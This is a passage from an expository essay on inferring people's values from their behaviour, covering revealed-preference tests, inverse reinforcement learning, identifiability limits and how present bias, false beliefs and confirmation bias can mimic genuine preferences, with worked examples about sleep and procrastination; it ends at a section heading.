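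The observer has to know these functions, and the person has to reach the limit on every day observed. The functions also have to increase with the time spent on each activity, so a minimum such as a ten-hour shift doesn't fit unless the observer first subtracts those hours from the day. The resulting utility function no longer has to show diminishing returns, so the test allows even more kinds of preferences than Afriat's.

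Krishnamurthy's own applications include a radar that divides its time among several targets. An observer who controls the targets can change how they move, and therefore how hard each one is to track, as often as the test requires. Researchers can't change the demands on a person's time, such as a commute, that freely.

### Tests on hours of work

Wages are the obvious source of price changes. Famulari used the 1982–85 US Consumer Expenditure Survey to apply GARP to hours of work together with nine categories of spending. Each household reported only one year, so Famulari sorted similar households into 23 groups and treated each group as one person facing different wages, prices and taxes.

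Choices about working hours were much less consistent than choices about spending. In the median group, 13% of the comparisons involving hours violated GARP, and 23% did when the comparisons were limited to households with similar incomes, where the test is stronger. For spending alone, the median was 0.7%.

Famulari found that errors in reported hours could explain the violations. The survey doesn't record hourly wages, so they have to be calculated as earnings divided by hours. If someone who earns $400 for 40 hours reports 50 hours, the calculated wage is $8 instead of $10, and a moderately paid person with an ordinary week appears to be badly paid and working long hours. Underreporting hours makes people appear well paid and working very little. A pair with one person of each kind violates GARP. In simulations that began with perfectly consistent choices, errors in hours about twice as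 large as those found in a validation study produced as many violations as the real data. When Famulari instead predicted each worker's wage from their characteristics, 22 of the 23 groups were broadly consistent.

This moderately supports treating hours as choices. But predicted wages probably vary less than true ones, which makes the test easier to pass. Famulari also counts all time outside paid work as leisure, so a person could pass however they divided that time between sleep and television.

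*Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) derives a GARP condition for each adult in a household, with both adults' hours and purchased goods as inputs to household production. *Revealed Preference and Time Series Analyses of U.S. Macroeconomic Aggregates* adds household production to national data and finds that the changes in hours of household production as more women took paid jobs fit a single utility-maximizing "representative" consumer. That is weak evidence about any actual person, and the same work finds that adding up data over longer periods reduces the power of the test.

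Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of calculated wages because the experimenter sets the pay. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) reports one in which participants trade off effort at a real task against leisure. But it is doubtful whether the results carry over to daily life. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found moderate correlations between people's consistency in different experimental tasks, but none between their consistency in experiments and in scanner records of their shopping. It would therefore be risky to assume that people whose shopping satisfies GARP also satisfy it in how they spend their time.

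### Choices that vary from night to night

GARP treats each choice as exact, but nobody sleeps exactly six hours every night. The usual way to allow for this is the logit rule, which physicists and computer scientists know as the Boltzmann or softmax rule. Better options are more likely, but no option has a probability of zero:

probability of option a = exp(Q(a)/σ) / sum of exp(Q/σ) over all options

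Q is the value of an option and σ is the amount of noise. If σ is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best option. If it is very large, they choose nearly at random. Rearranging the rule shows what an observer can recover:

Q(a) − Q(b) = σ × ln(how often a / how often b)

Suppose a person sleeps five hours on 20 nights, six on 60 and seven on 20, over 100 workdays with ten hours of work each. Six hours is then worth about 1.1σ more than either alternative, since ln(60/20) is about 1.1. In the logarithmic formula without floors, these two differences give weights of about 45σ on sleep and 60σ on other time. Their ratio is 3 to 4, the same ratio that a single six-hour night gives.

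The spread across nights also lets the observer estimate the size of the weights relative to the noise, but not the size of either alone. Someone with strong preferences and a lot of noise can behave exactly like someone with weak preferences and little noise. Adding the same amount to the value of every option doesn't change behavior, so the observer can learn that the person prefers six hours of sleep to seven, but not whether they enjoy sleeping at all.

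### Tonight's choice and tomorrow's tiredness

Going to bed late also affects the next day. Economists model such choices with dynamic discrete choice, in which a person picks an option, the choice changes their situation, and they pick again. Inverse reinforcement learning does much the same. In their survey, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived independently at nearly the same mathematics. In both, the logit rule applies to the total value of an option:

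Q = reward now + discount factor × expected value of the situation that follows

Economists and IRL researchers interpret the randomness differently. In the economists' model, the person always takes the best option, and choices look random because the observer can't see everything that matters on a given night, such as a headache or a call from a friend. In Bayesian IRL, an early version by Ramachandran and Amir, the randomness consists of mistakes. Another version, maximum causal entropy IRL, assumes as little about behavior as it can while still matching what the person did on average, and it is almost equivalent to the economists' model. So two researchers could fit nearly the same equation to the same diary and disagree about whether the five-hour nights were mistakes or the best choices at the time.

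A bigger problem is that the observer wants to know the reward but can learn only differences in Q from the data. With two situations, rested and tired, and two bedtimes, early and late, the observer gets two numbers from behavior, the probability of an early night in each situation. The rewards alone are four numbers, and the observer also needs the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what sleep does. Rawat and Rust mention that one reward function, the logarithm of how often the person chose each option, fits any behavior perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the observer has found what the person wants.

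The data can't separate a person who likes sleeping from one who sleeps to feel rested the next day. An observer can add a bonus to tonight's sleep for the rested morning it leads to, and subtract a matching amount from every evening that starts rested. With the right discounting, the predicted behavior stays exactly the same. The difference shows only when the connection between sleep and tiredness changes. If a drug made five hours as restful as seven, the person who likes sleeping would have a reason to stay in bed that the other lacks.

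Researchers deal with this by assuming part of the answer. They can fix the reward of one option in every situation and measure the rest against it. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read serialized fiction. The study sets the value of quitting to zero, which is reasonable for a publisher deciding where to put a paywall. But for someone watching episodes at midnight, quitting means going to sleep, and the value of sleep is what the researcher is trying to infer. If the fixed reward is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but may give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

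The alternative is to observe the same person in settings where the same choices have different consequences. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. Workdays and holidays might serve as the two environments if the person wants the same things on both, because staying up late has milder consequences when there is no alarm the next morning.

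Researchers also usually assume that people's beliefs about consequences are correct. The laboratory volunteers who slept six hours a night are a reason to doubt this for sleep, because they kept getting worse without rating themselves any worse. An observer who assumes that people know how sleep loss affects them will mistake their ignorance for a low weight on being alert.

Despite these problems, the methods have worked well in some settings. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues used IRL on 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers face thousands of different rates of exchange between minutes and scenery, whereas someone deciding when to go to bed always trades one minute of sleep for one minute of something else.

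### Predicting without identifying

More data of the same kind may add nothing. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies a decision-maker who plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again. Most people manage their weeks roughly this way. The model is far simpler than a person, with quadratic costs and situations that change linearly, but that simplicity makes exact results possible.

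In this model, the best action is a straight-line function of the current situation. With one choice, such as bedtime, and one fact about the situation, such as tiredness, a slope and an intercept fully describe a person's behavior. An observer who measures exactly can calculate both from two evenings with different levels of tiredness, and later evenings add no information. So if the person's objective has three unknown parameters, no number of evenings will determine all three.

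Yet the observer can predict every future bedtime perfectly, even with the wrong weights. Jin and colleagues prove that all objectives that fit the observed actions also agree on any situation that is a weighted combination of those already seen, including extrapolations along the same line. For other situations, they give only a bound on the error. The two sets of floors likewise agreed about sleep on every shift up to 13 hours.

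### Several objectives and many people

The methods described so far mostly recover a single utility or reward. Inverse multiobjective optimization instead starts from a list of separate objectives, such as health and income, and looks for the weights that would make an observed choice best. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, describe an early example in which Chan and colleagues (2014) inferred the weights on several known criteria in cancer therapy from a single noisy observation. The inferred weights led to clinically acceptable treatments.

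The approach relies on efficient choices, meaning those that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. If the problem is convex (it has no dents), every efficient choice is the best one for some set of weights in a weighted sum of the objectives. An observer who knows the objectives can therefore search for weights that make the observed choice the best one.

Dong and Zeng apply this to many people at once, assuming that they share the same objectives and limits but differ in their weights. They illustrate the danger of ignoring those differences with an example in which everyone wants two quantities to be as small as possible, but half the people care mainly about one and half mainly about the other. An analyst who treats all the choices as noisy copies of a single ideal choice gets an average that nobody would pick. The point on the edge of the feasible region that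 best explains this average implies that people want both quantities to be as large as possible, the opposite of the truth. Similarly, if half of a sample sleeps six hours and half sleeps nine, a model fitted to the average of seven and a half describes none of them.

To avoid this, Dong and Zeng's method tries many sets of weights, computes the best choice for each, and matches each person to the nearest of those choices. It then adjusts its estimate of the shared objectives to make the matches closer, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, this recovers both the objectives and each person's weights as the data grow.

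Those conditions are hard to meet. The proof assumes that choices contain no noise and that no other set of objectives could account for all the same efficient choices. Dong and Zeng give two problems with different objectives but exactly the same efficient choices. The same choice implies a weight of 0.5 on the first objective in one problem and 0.6 in the other, and no amount of data on choices could show which is right.

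Different weights must also lead to different choices. This fails whenever limits decide the outcome, as they did with the 16-hour shift.

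## Why a bias can produce the same hours as a value

The methods in the last section assume that people choose what they want, apart from some noise. Someone with a present bias violates this assumption, because at eleven at night they give sleep less weight than they would endorse at noon. An observer who knows neither how strong the bias is nor how much the person values sleep can't work out either from the hours alone.

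### Two people with the same day

Take the logarithmic formula without floors and multiply the weight on sleep by a factor b. If b is 1, there is no bias. If b is 0.7, sleep gets only 70% of its considered weight when the person decides:

utility when deciding = b × a_s ln(sleep) + a_w ln(work) + a_o ln(other)

The considered weights add up to 1, so work and other time together have a weight of 1 − a_s. Each activity still gets time in proportion to the weight it has in the decision, which gives:

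sleep / (24 − sleep) = b × a_s / (1 − a_s)

For a six-hour night, the left side is 6/18, or 1/3. If b is 1, then a_s is 0.25 and the person's ideal night is a quarter of 24 hours, the six they actually sleep. If b is 0.7, then a_s / (1 − a_s) is 1 / (3 × 0.7), or 0.476, so a_s is 0.323 and the ideal night is 7.74 hours. In that case, the bias makes the person sleep about an hour and three quarters less than they want to.

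Other values of b fit equally well. The ideal night is 9.6 hours if b is 0.5, 6.49 hours if b is 0.9, and 5.05 hours if b is 1.25. A b of 1.25 might describe someone who worries about sleep more than they think they should.

More diaries don't help tell the two people apart, because the decision depends only on the product of b and a_s. Both people react identically to any change in shifts, wages or travel times. With a fixed 12-hour shift, for example, they both sleep 5.14 hours. Both also satisfy GARP, the consistency test from the last section, because each maximizes a stable formula, so passing the test doesn't rule out a bias.

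Even someone who knew that b was 0.7 would need the rest of the formula to find the ideal night. The ideal night is 6 hours 21 minutes if the formula has floors of 5, 8 and 3 hours. It is 7 hours 14 minutes if there are no floors but the person works a fixed ten-hour shift, so that the bias affects only how they split the other 14 hours. The fixed shift may be more realistic, because people usually agree to their working hours long before bedtime.

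### False beliefs and hidden limits

Ignorance can produce the same hours as present bias. Suppose someone cares about sleep only because it makes them alert, and believes it adds only 70% as much alertness as it really does. This belief multiplies the correct weight by 0.7, so the algebra is the same as before. Good evidence about sleep would change this person's bedtime, but it would do little for the person with a present bias, who already knows what sleep does.

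Researchers can sometimes recover beliefs from choices if the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust give the example of a tennis study by Anderson and colleagues, in which the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The reward for a night's sleep is harder to specify.

Now suppose that a baby makes it impossible to sleep more than six hours. Any weight on sleep of 0.25 or more then produces exactly six hours, including the 0.323 of the person with a present bias. But here a second day can help:

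| Explanation | Considered weight on sleep | Ideal night (hours) | Usual night | Night with a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and informed choice | 0.25 | 6 | 6 | 5.14 |
| Present bias, b = 0.7 | 0.323 | 7.74 | 6 | 5.14 |
| Underestimates the benefit by 30% | 0.323 | 7.74 | 6 | 5.14 |
| Can't sleep more than six hours | 0.323 | 7.74 | 6 | 6 |

With 12 hours left after the shift, the person with the baby would like 6.2 hours of sleep and gets six. The limit is therefore detectable, because their sleep doesn't change when the shift is longer. An observer who doesn't know about the baby may still wrongly conclude that this person needs almost six hours whatever happens.

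### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) makes the problem much more general. It describes behavior as the result of applying a "planner" to a reward function. The reward function contains what the person wants. The planner contains everything about how they turn wants into actions, including biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness. In the example, a_s belongs to the reward function and b to the planner.

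They then give the observer perfect knowledge of behavior, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Even so, any reward function whatsoever fits. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces the observed behavior regardless. Armstrong (2017), in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, lists several combinations that always fit. For the person who sleeps six hours, they would be roughly these:

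- They want 7.74 hours of sleep and have a present bias.
- They are perfectly rational, and what they want is to do exactly what they do.
- They are perfectly anti-rational, always pick the worst option, and hate everything they do.
- They want nothing at all and simply behave this way.
- Their wants are the exact opposite of those in the first explanation, and their planning turns every want upside down.

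This ambiguity is worse than those in the last section. An observer can identify someone's rewards by watching them in two sufficiently different environments, but only if the observer already knows how the person plans. Here the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment, so further observation would add no information.

The choice among these explanations matters a great deal when a machine acts on the person's behalf. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. Without further assumptions, the machine can't rule out that this function is the person's true one.

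### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Most of the explanations on the list are silly, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and reward fit the behavior, a program can generate that behavior by applying the planner to the reward. The shortest program for the behavior is therefore never much longer than the shortest program for a fitting pair. A few more lines turn a program for the behavior into one of the silly pairs, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. So the silly pairs are always within a few lines of the simplest fitting pair. The upside-down version of the sensible explanation adds only two minus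 signs, one in the planner and one in the reward.

The other premise is that the sensible pair is considerably longer. This is a conjecture, supported by three reasons. First, real biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as irrational, both across cultures and with their own earlier answers when the questions come in a different order. Third, centuries of work on rationality haven't produced a simple procedure for inferring what people want from their behavior.

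This premise is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the shortest program for someone's behavior stored their wants and their biases separately. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the silly ones, and perhaps slightly shorter, because the silly ones would have to contain it. Physicists face a similar choice when they split the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and they don't usually conclude that simplicity is useless. Still, a margin of a few lines is very thin, because a program's length depends on the programming language. That margin also wouldn't reliably rule out the upside-down version. The argument seems to us convincing against relying on simplicity alone, but much less convincing against using it with other evidence.

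### What would rule out the silly explanations

The AI researcher Rohin Shah answered Armstrong's post with two reasons for calling something a bias. The first is that people would happily accept a well-designed change to themselves that removed their biases. The person with b = 0.7 would presumably welcome a pill that made the next episode less tempting at eleven, but a person whose ideal night is six hours would turn down one that made them sleep nearly eight.

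Shah pointed out a weakness in this approach. It relies on what people say they would accept, but when their words and behavior disagree, the behavior may reflect their real values. For example, someone may tell a doctor they would love to go to bed earlier, because that is what people tell doctors.

Shah's other reason is that a bias affects many different activities. If someone stays up too late, skips the gym and starts every essay the night before it is due, present bias can explain all three. An observer who leaves out the bias needs a separate explanation for each, such as a liking for little sleep, a dislike of exercise and a preference for writing under pressure. Shah therefore suggested judging a planner by how simple it makes the inferred reward for a task the observer hasn't seen. Of the explanations on the list, Shah thought this would probably leave only the sensible one and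 its opposite, in which the person has the reverse values and acts against them. To choose between those two, one could assume that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks.

We find this reply better because it describes how to gather evidence that could contradict the observer's guess. If the person who stayed up late handed in every essay early, a general present bias would look less likely. But Shah conceded that the method is less clear when an observer tries to infer all of a person's values from all of their behavior, and called the possible solutions "hacks".

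Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people constantly judge each other's wants and biases, and often agree. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, and they compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be. A follow-up post, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple assumptions can be enough to single out a reasonable reward function. Assuming that b is 1 is also a normative assumption, though researchers who make it rarely call it one. Models that estimate the bias and the values jointly need their own assumptions too.

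The problem doesn't depend on bizarre planners. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who choose between two options, sometimes without paying much attention and with a pull towards a default. In its model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = attention × (value of A − value of B) + pull towards A

Suppose someone watches the next episode on three nights out of four, so the log-odds of watching are ln 3, or 1.1. They may pay full attention and value the episode 1.1 units more than sleep. Or they may value sleep one unit more, pay half as much attention, and feel a pull of 1.6 towards the episode because it plays by default. The paper proves that for any values, some set of defaults makes them fit the data, so neither more choices of the same kind nor a larger model can recover what people would prefer on reflection. If there are no defaults, we can tell from each choice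 probability which option the person values more, but not by how much.

### When plans reverse

An observer may know exactly how someone's bias works and still be unable to tell what they would do without it. In the sleep example, knowing that b was 0.7 was enough to calculate the ideal night, because the logarithmic formula fixed everything else. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) covers the case without such a formula, where each action in each situation can have any reward.

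Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is at most 1. Hyperbolic discounting, which generally describes people better, multiplies it by 1 / (1 + kt). This multiplier falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so people can reverse their plans as a reward gets closer. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

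Their example is a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than the 0 for going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

What the person does next depends on how they deal with the reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins the gym expecting to exercise, then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never joins. The person who makes the same bedtime plan every noon and drops it every night is naive.

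Skalse and Abate prove that for every reward function, another produces exactly the same behavior under the person's own discounting but a different best course of action under exponential discounting. This holds for all three types, with some noise in their choices, in almost any environment with a limited number of steps. It requires only that the two kinds of discounting shrink a reward one step away by different amounts.

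We can change the numbers in the gym example to see how this happens to a naive person:

| | Original rewards | Changed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −40 |
| Staying at home from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Value of joining, as it looks at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising compared with going home, after joining | −1 | −1 |
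| Best course if all steps count equally | Join and exercise | Never join |

A person with the changed rewards loves signing up and dreads everything that follows. Both people join the gym and then usually go home instead of exercising, with exceptions on the same occasions. Without the bias, the person with the changed rewards would never have joined, while the other would exercise. Even an observer with unlimited data on their behavior and knowledge of the exact discount function couldn't tell which was which.

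We could rule out the second column with an ordinary assumption, for instance that going home is equally pleasant whether or not the person has just bought a membership. But that assumption is about what the person wants, and we can't confirm it from their behavior.

### Watching choices without seeing how they turn out

People also have to learn what is good for them, and a bias can distort that learning. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this learning as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed probability of success that they don't know. The options might be bedtimes, and a success might be a good next day.

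The person chooses by Thompson sampling. They draw one plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs, pick the option with the highest draw, and update their beliefs after seeing the result. An option they know little about sometimes gets a high draw, so they keep trying different options until the evidence is fairly clear. The observer sees only the choices. In the bedtime version, the observer knows when the person went to bed but not how the mornings were or how the person felt.

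In the simplest kind of bias, the person perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, whatever they expected. An option then seems to succeed at this rate:

perceived rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

To a biased person with u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, options that really succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this person behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a world where the second set of numbers is true. Both people start with the same beliefs and are equally likely to record a success from any given option, so they form the same beliefs and make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long an observer watches. In simulations, machine-learning classifiers and even the best possible statistical rule guessed who was biased with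 50% accuracy.

This is a smaller problem if we only want to know which option is best for the person. As long as u is larger than v, the perceived rates are in the same order as the true ones, so the biased person still tends towards the best option. The order reverses only if v is larger, as in one simulated case with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8. It is hard to imagine such a person, who would mistake bad mornings for good ones more often than they recognize good ones.

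Confirmation bias does more damage because what the person perceives depends on what they already believe. In this version, they always notice successes, but the more they expect an option to succeed, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. Someone convinced that six hours of sleep is enough blames a bad morning on the coffee. Each morning they count as good makes them more confident, so they are more likely to miss the next bad one.

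Biechy and colleagues prove that a person with this bias has a nonzero chance of getting stuck on a worse option forever, if they don't start out too optimistic about the alternatives. As their confidence grows, the chances of noticing a failure and of trying something else both shrink so fast that the person may never do either. In a simulation with four options, the biased person lost 17 times as much as the unbiased one over 1,000 rounds. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased person got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time.

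### Interventions that expose a bias

An observer who can change the results can detect confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues propose a test in which the observer makes one option fail every time for a number of rounds. An unbiased person notices and gives up on the option, while a person with confirmation bias who is already confident in it explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The paper proves that for any error rate above zero, there is a finite number of forced failures after which a single choice is enough to tell the two people apart.

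In simulations, the test separated the two types well after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the choice, and after 27 rounds when the person chose freely and the option failed whenever they picked it. The guaranteed number of rounds was 260. Unbiased people had fewer failures when they chose freely, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1, because they could stop picking the failing option.

The test doesn't work for every bias. If someone sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), they see the forced failures exactly as an unbiased person does, so the test can't distinguish the two. If v is above zero, they mistake some of the forced failures for successes, so a difference appears, but the paper doesn't establish how quickly. When confirmation bias is weak, the two types behave so similarly that 600 rounds may not be enough to tell them apart. Nobody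 has shown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

Sixteen failures in a row would make most people stop using any real product, and Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to, using evidence that participants can check. For sleep, a test might show people their own reaction times each morning. Someone who had underestimated the effects of short nights might then go to bed earlier, while someone with a strong confirmation bias would find a reason to dismiss the numbers.

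The person with b = 0.7 would probably carry on as before, since they never doubted that sleep was good for them. Someone who knows the costs and accepts them would too, so the test can't separate present bias from a considered choice. Experiments on sleep and present bias use other interventions, such as letting people restrict their own later choices.

### How large the errors can be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small mistake in a model of behavior can lead to a large mistake about what people want. This matters if every model of behavior is somewhat wrong. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, they rank all ways of behaving identically, and at 1, in opposite order. At 0.5, they are roughly unrelated, like almost any two reward functions picked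 at random.

If the observer gets the discount rate wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. Suppose someone can go straight to bed or watch an episode first, and discounts each step by 0.99. Add 990 to the reward for starting the episode and subtract 1,000 from the reward one step later. The later change is worth −990 now, so the person's behavior doesn't change. At a discount rate of 0.98, it would be worth −980, and the episode would be 10 units more attractive. With larger numbers, this difference can outweigh everything else the person cares about.

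Wrong beliefs about consequences can also produce the same hours as a value. Suppose a person thinks an early night leads to a good day 80% of the time. An early night is then worth 8 on average if the rewards are 10 for a good day and 0 for a bad one, but also if they are 60 and −200. If the real chance is 70%, the first pair makes the early night worth 7 and the second makes it worth −18. Because the person acts on the 80% belief, we can't tell from their behavior which pair is right.

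For the standard noisy models of choice, Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behavior can produce a reward function that is almost the opposite of the true one. For example, if someone who is nearly indifferent chooses the early night 51% of the time and the observer records 49%, the inferred preference is reversed, although little is at stake in that case. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that mistakes about what people are able to do can be catastrophic in some cases. But a mistake about the amount of noise in the choices is harmless, because it only rescales the rewards.

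These are worst cases. One pair of reward functions with a large error is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the error would be small for most other pairs. It is implausible that a person gets 990 units of pleasure from pressing play and loses 1,000 a moment later. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems, as long as the restricted set still includes the true reward.

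The logarithmic formula is a very strong restriction of this kind, and it keeps the errors moderate. If the true b is 0.7 and the observer is off by 0.05 in either direction, the inferred ideal night changes by less than 25 minutes. But that assumes the formula is right, and changing it by adding the floors of 5, 8 and 3 hours moved the ideal night by 83 minutes.

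## Estimating values and biases together

An observer who doesn't know how biased someone is can list possible people, some with a bias and some without, and work out how likely each would be to behave as this person did. Bayes' rule turns those likelihoods into a probability for each combination of values and bias:

P(values, bias | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | values, bias) × P(values, bias)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, comes from a model of choice such as the logit rule. The second, the prior, is how common the observer assumed each combination was before seeing any behavior.

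When two combinations of values and biases predict the same behavior, their relative probability depends only on the prior. Suppose the observer of the six-hour night considers just two kinds of people: unbiased people whose ideal night is six hours, and people with b = 0.7 whose ideal night is 7.74 hours. Both sleep six hours, so their likelihoods are equal. If the observer initially thinks the biased kind is three times as common, the probability of a bias stays at 75% even after a thousand such nights. With even prior odds, it stays at 50%.

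The list is also part of the prior, because anyone left off it has a probability of zero. Researchers avoid the impossibility results of the last section by leaving out, for example, a person who hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Data help when the people on the list would behave differently from one another, which is more likely if the observer can follow a decision over several days.

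### Alice's nine days

In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or relaxes, which leaves it unchanged. If she works by the ninth day, she later gets a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. An IRL algorithm uses her daily choices to estimate R, which stands for how much she cares about the task.

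Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth. If she were fully rational, she would work on the first day or never, since waiting only adds to the penalty.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. The first assumes that she picks the best action apart from random errors of unknown size. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to R being too small to make the work worthwhile, which would mean she doesn't care about the task. When she does the work, its estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it began. Under this model, only very large random errors can explain both the delay and the work, and choices that random contain little information about R. The second model allows that Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter, and estimates R, the size of the errors and the strength of the discounting together. It never assigns a high probability to her not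 caring.

A simplified version shows what her behavior reveals. Suppose the reward arrives one day after the work, Alice makes no random errors, the penalty is negligible, and she always believes she will work tomorrow. With hyperbolic discounting of strength k, her options look like this:

working today = −1 + R / (1 + k)

working tomorrow = −1 / (1 + k) + R / (1 + 2k)

Alice prefers to leave the work until tomorrow whenever R is below 1 + 2k. On the last day she can't wait any longer, and she works if R is above 1 + k. So if she finishes at the last minute, R must be between 2 and 3 when k is 1, and between 5 and 9 when k is 4. No value of R fits when k is 0. Finishing at the last minute therefore shows that this Alice values the task more than she minds the work, but how much more depends on k, so the observer has to rely on a prior to estimate it.

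The model also depends heavily on the cost of work being fixed. In Skalse and Abate's proof about discounting, every action could have its own reward, but here only R can vary.

### Waiting for an easier day

Alice may have busy days and quiet ones, and put off the paper in the hope of a quiet one. Assuming a fixed cost rules out this innocent reason for delay. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) shows that if costs can vary in ways the observer doesn't see, the timing of a task no longer reveals a present bias.

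In Heidhues and Strack's model, a person multiplies the value of everything after today by b. The payoff from doing the task is a new random draw each day from the same distribution. The observer knows the exact chance that the person finishes on each day, given that they haven't already, but not the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack prove that if this chance never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any b, some distribution of payoffs fits the observed chances perfectly. The proof covers both people who fully foresee their bias and people who don't foresee it at all.

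One of their examples is a parking fine that someone must pay within ten days to avoid losing another $5. They compare a person without a present bias to one with b = 0.7 who faces a different distribution of costs. The two people's chances of paying differ by less than 1% on every day, and both are just over 50% in the final period. A rush at the deadline is therefore poor evidence of procrastination.

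In another example, an unbiased person must do a task on one of five days, and each day's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. On the fourth day, waiting is worth 0, the average payoff on the fifth, so the person acts half the time. On the third day, waiting is worth 0.25, so they act 37.5% of the time. Suppose an analyst knows the exact chance of acting on each day, along with the mean and spread of the payoffs, but assumes that the payoffs follow a normal, logistic or extreme-value distribution. The analyst's best estimate of b is between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the distribution, although the true value is 1. The normal distribution fits so closely that an analyst with real data would have little reason to doubt it.

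Heidhues and Strack suggest also measuring what the person would pay each day to keep the option of waiting. For a tax return, the analyst would ask how much they would pay to have someone else file it immediately with no hassle. As the deadline nears, the value of waiting falls more for a person waiting for a quiet day than for a person with a present bias. In the example, the analyst still learns almost nothing about b from five days of such answers, but can estimate it closely from 20 days if they know how the person discounts the more distant future.

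### Misjudged actions and long plans

Steinhardt and Evans warn about mistakes that a list of biases doesn't fix. An observer who wrongly believes a person could have done something may infer that the person strongly wanted not to do it. For example, the observer may conclude that a parent whose baby wakes at four dislikes sleeping until seven. Observers can make similar errors when they overestimate what a person knows or remembers. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. An observer who doesn't account for forgetting may also conclude that someone who often resets their password enjoys doing so.

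Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they simply enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all of them right, but a small error about how the plan works could bring its score below 99%, and a researcher who picks the more accurate model would then pick the wrong one. The mistake becomes visible only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first model wrongly predicts that the person will ignore it.

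Such plans are hard to see in the available data. Companies have short records of many people, and their long records mostly cover what people do online. A log might show a student reading course notes at one in the morning for a whole term but omit the exam and the internship it led to. An observer with only that log could wrongly conclude that the student stayed up late because they loved reading.

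Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or believe he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior accurately in many circumstances, so more data won't refute it. People reject it because of what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this knowledge can easily be turned into formal assumptions, and without those assumptions, a joint model would probably estimate that Bob values smoking highly.

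### Temptation on the way to lunch

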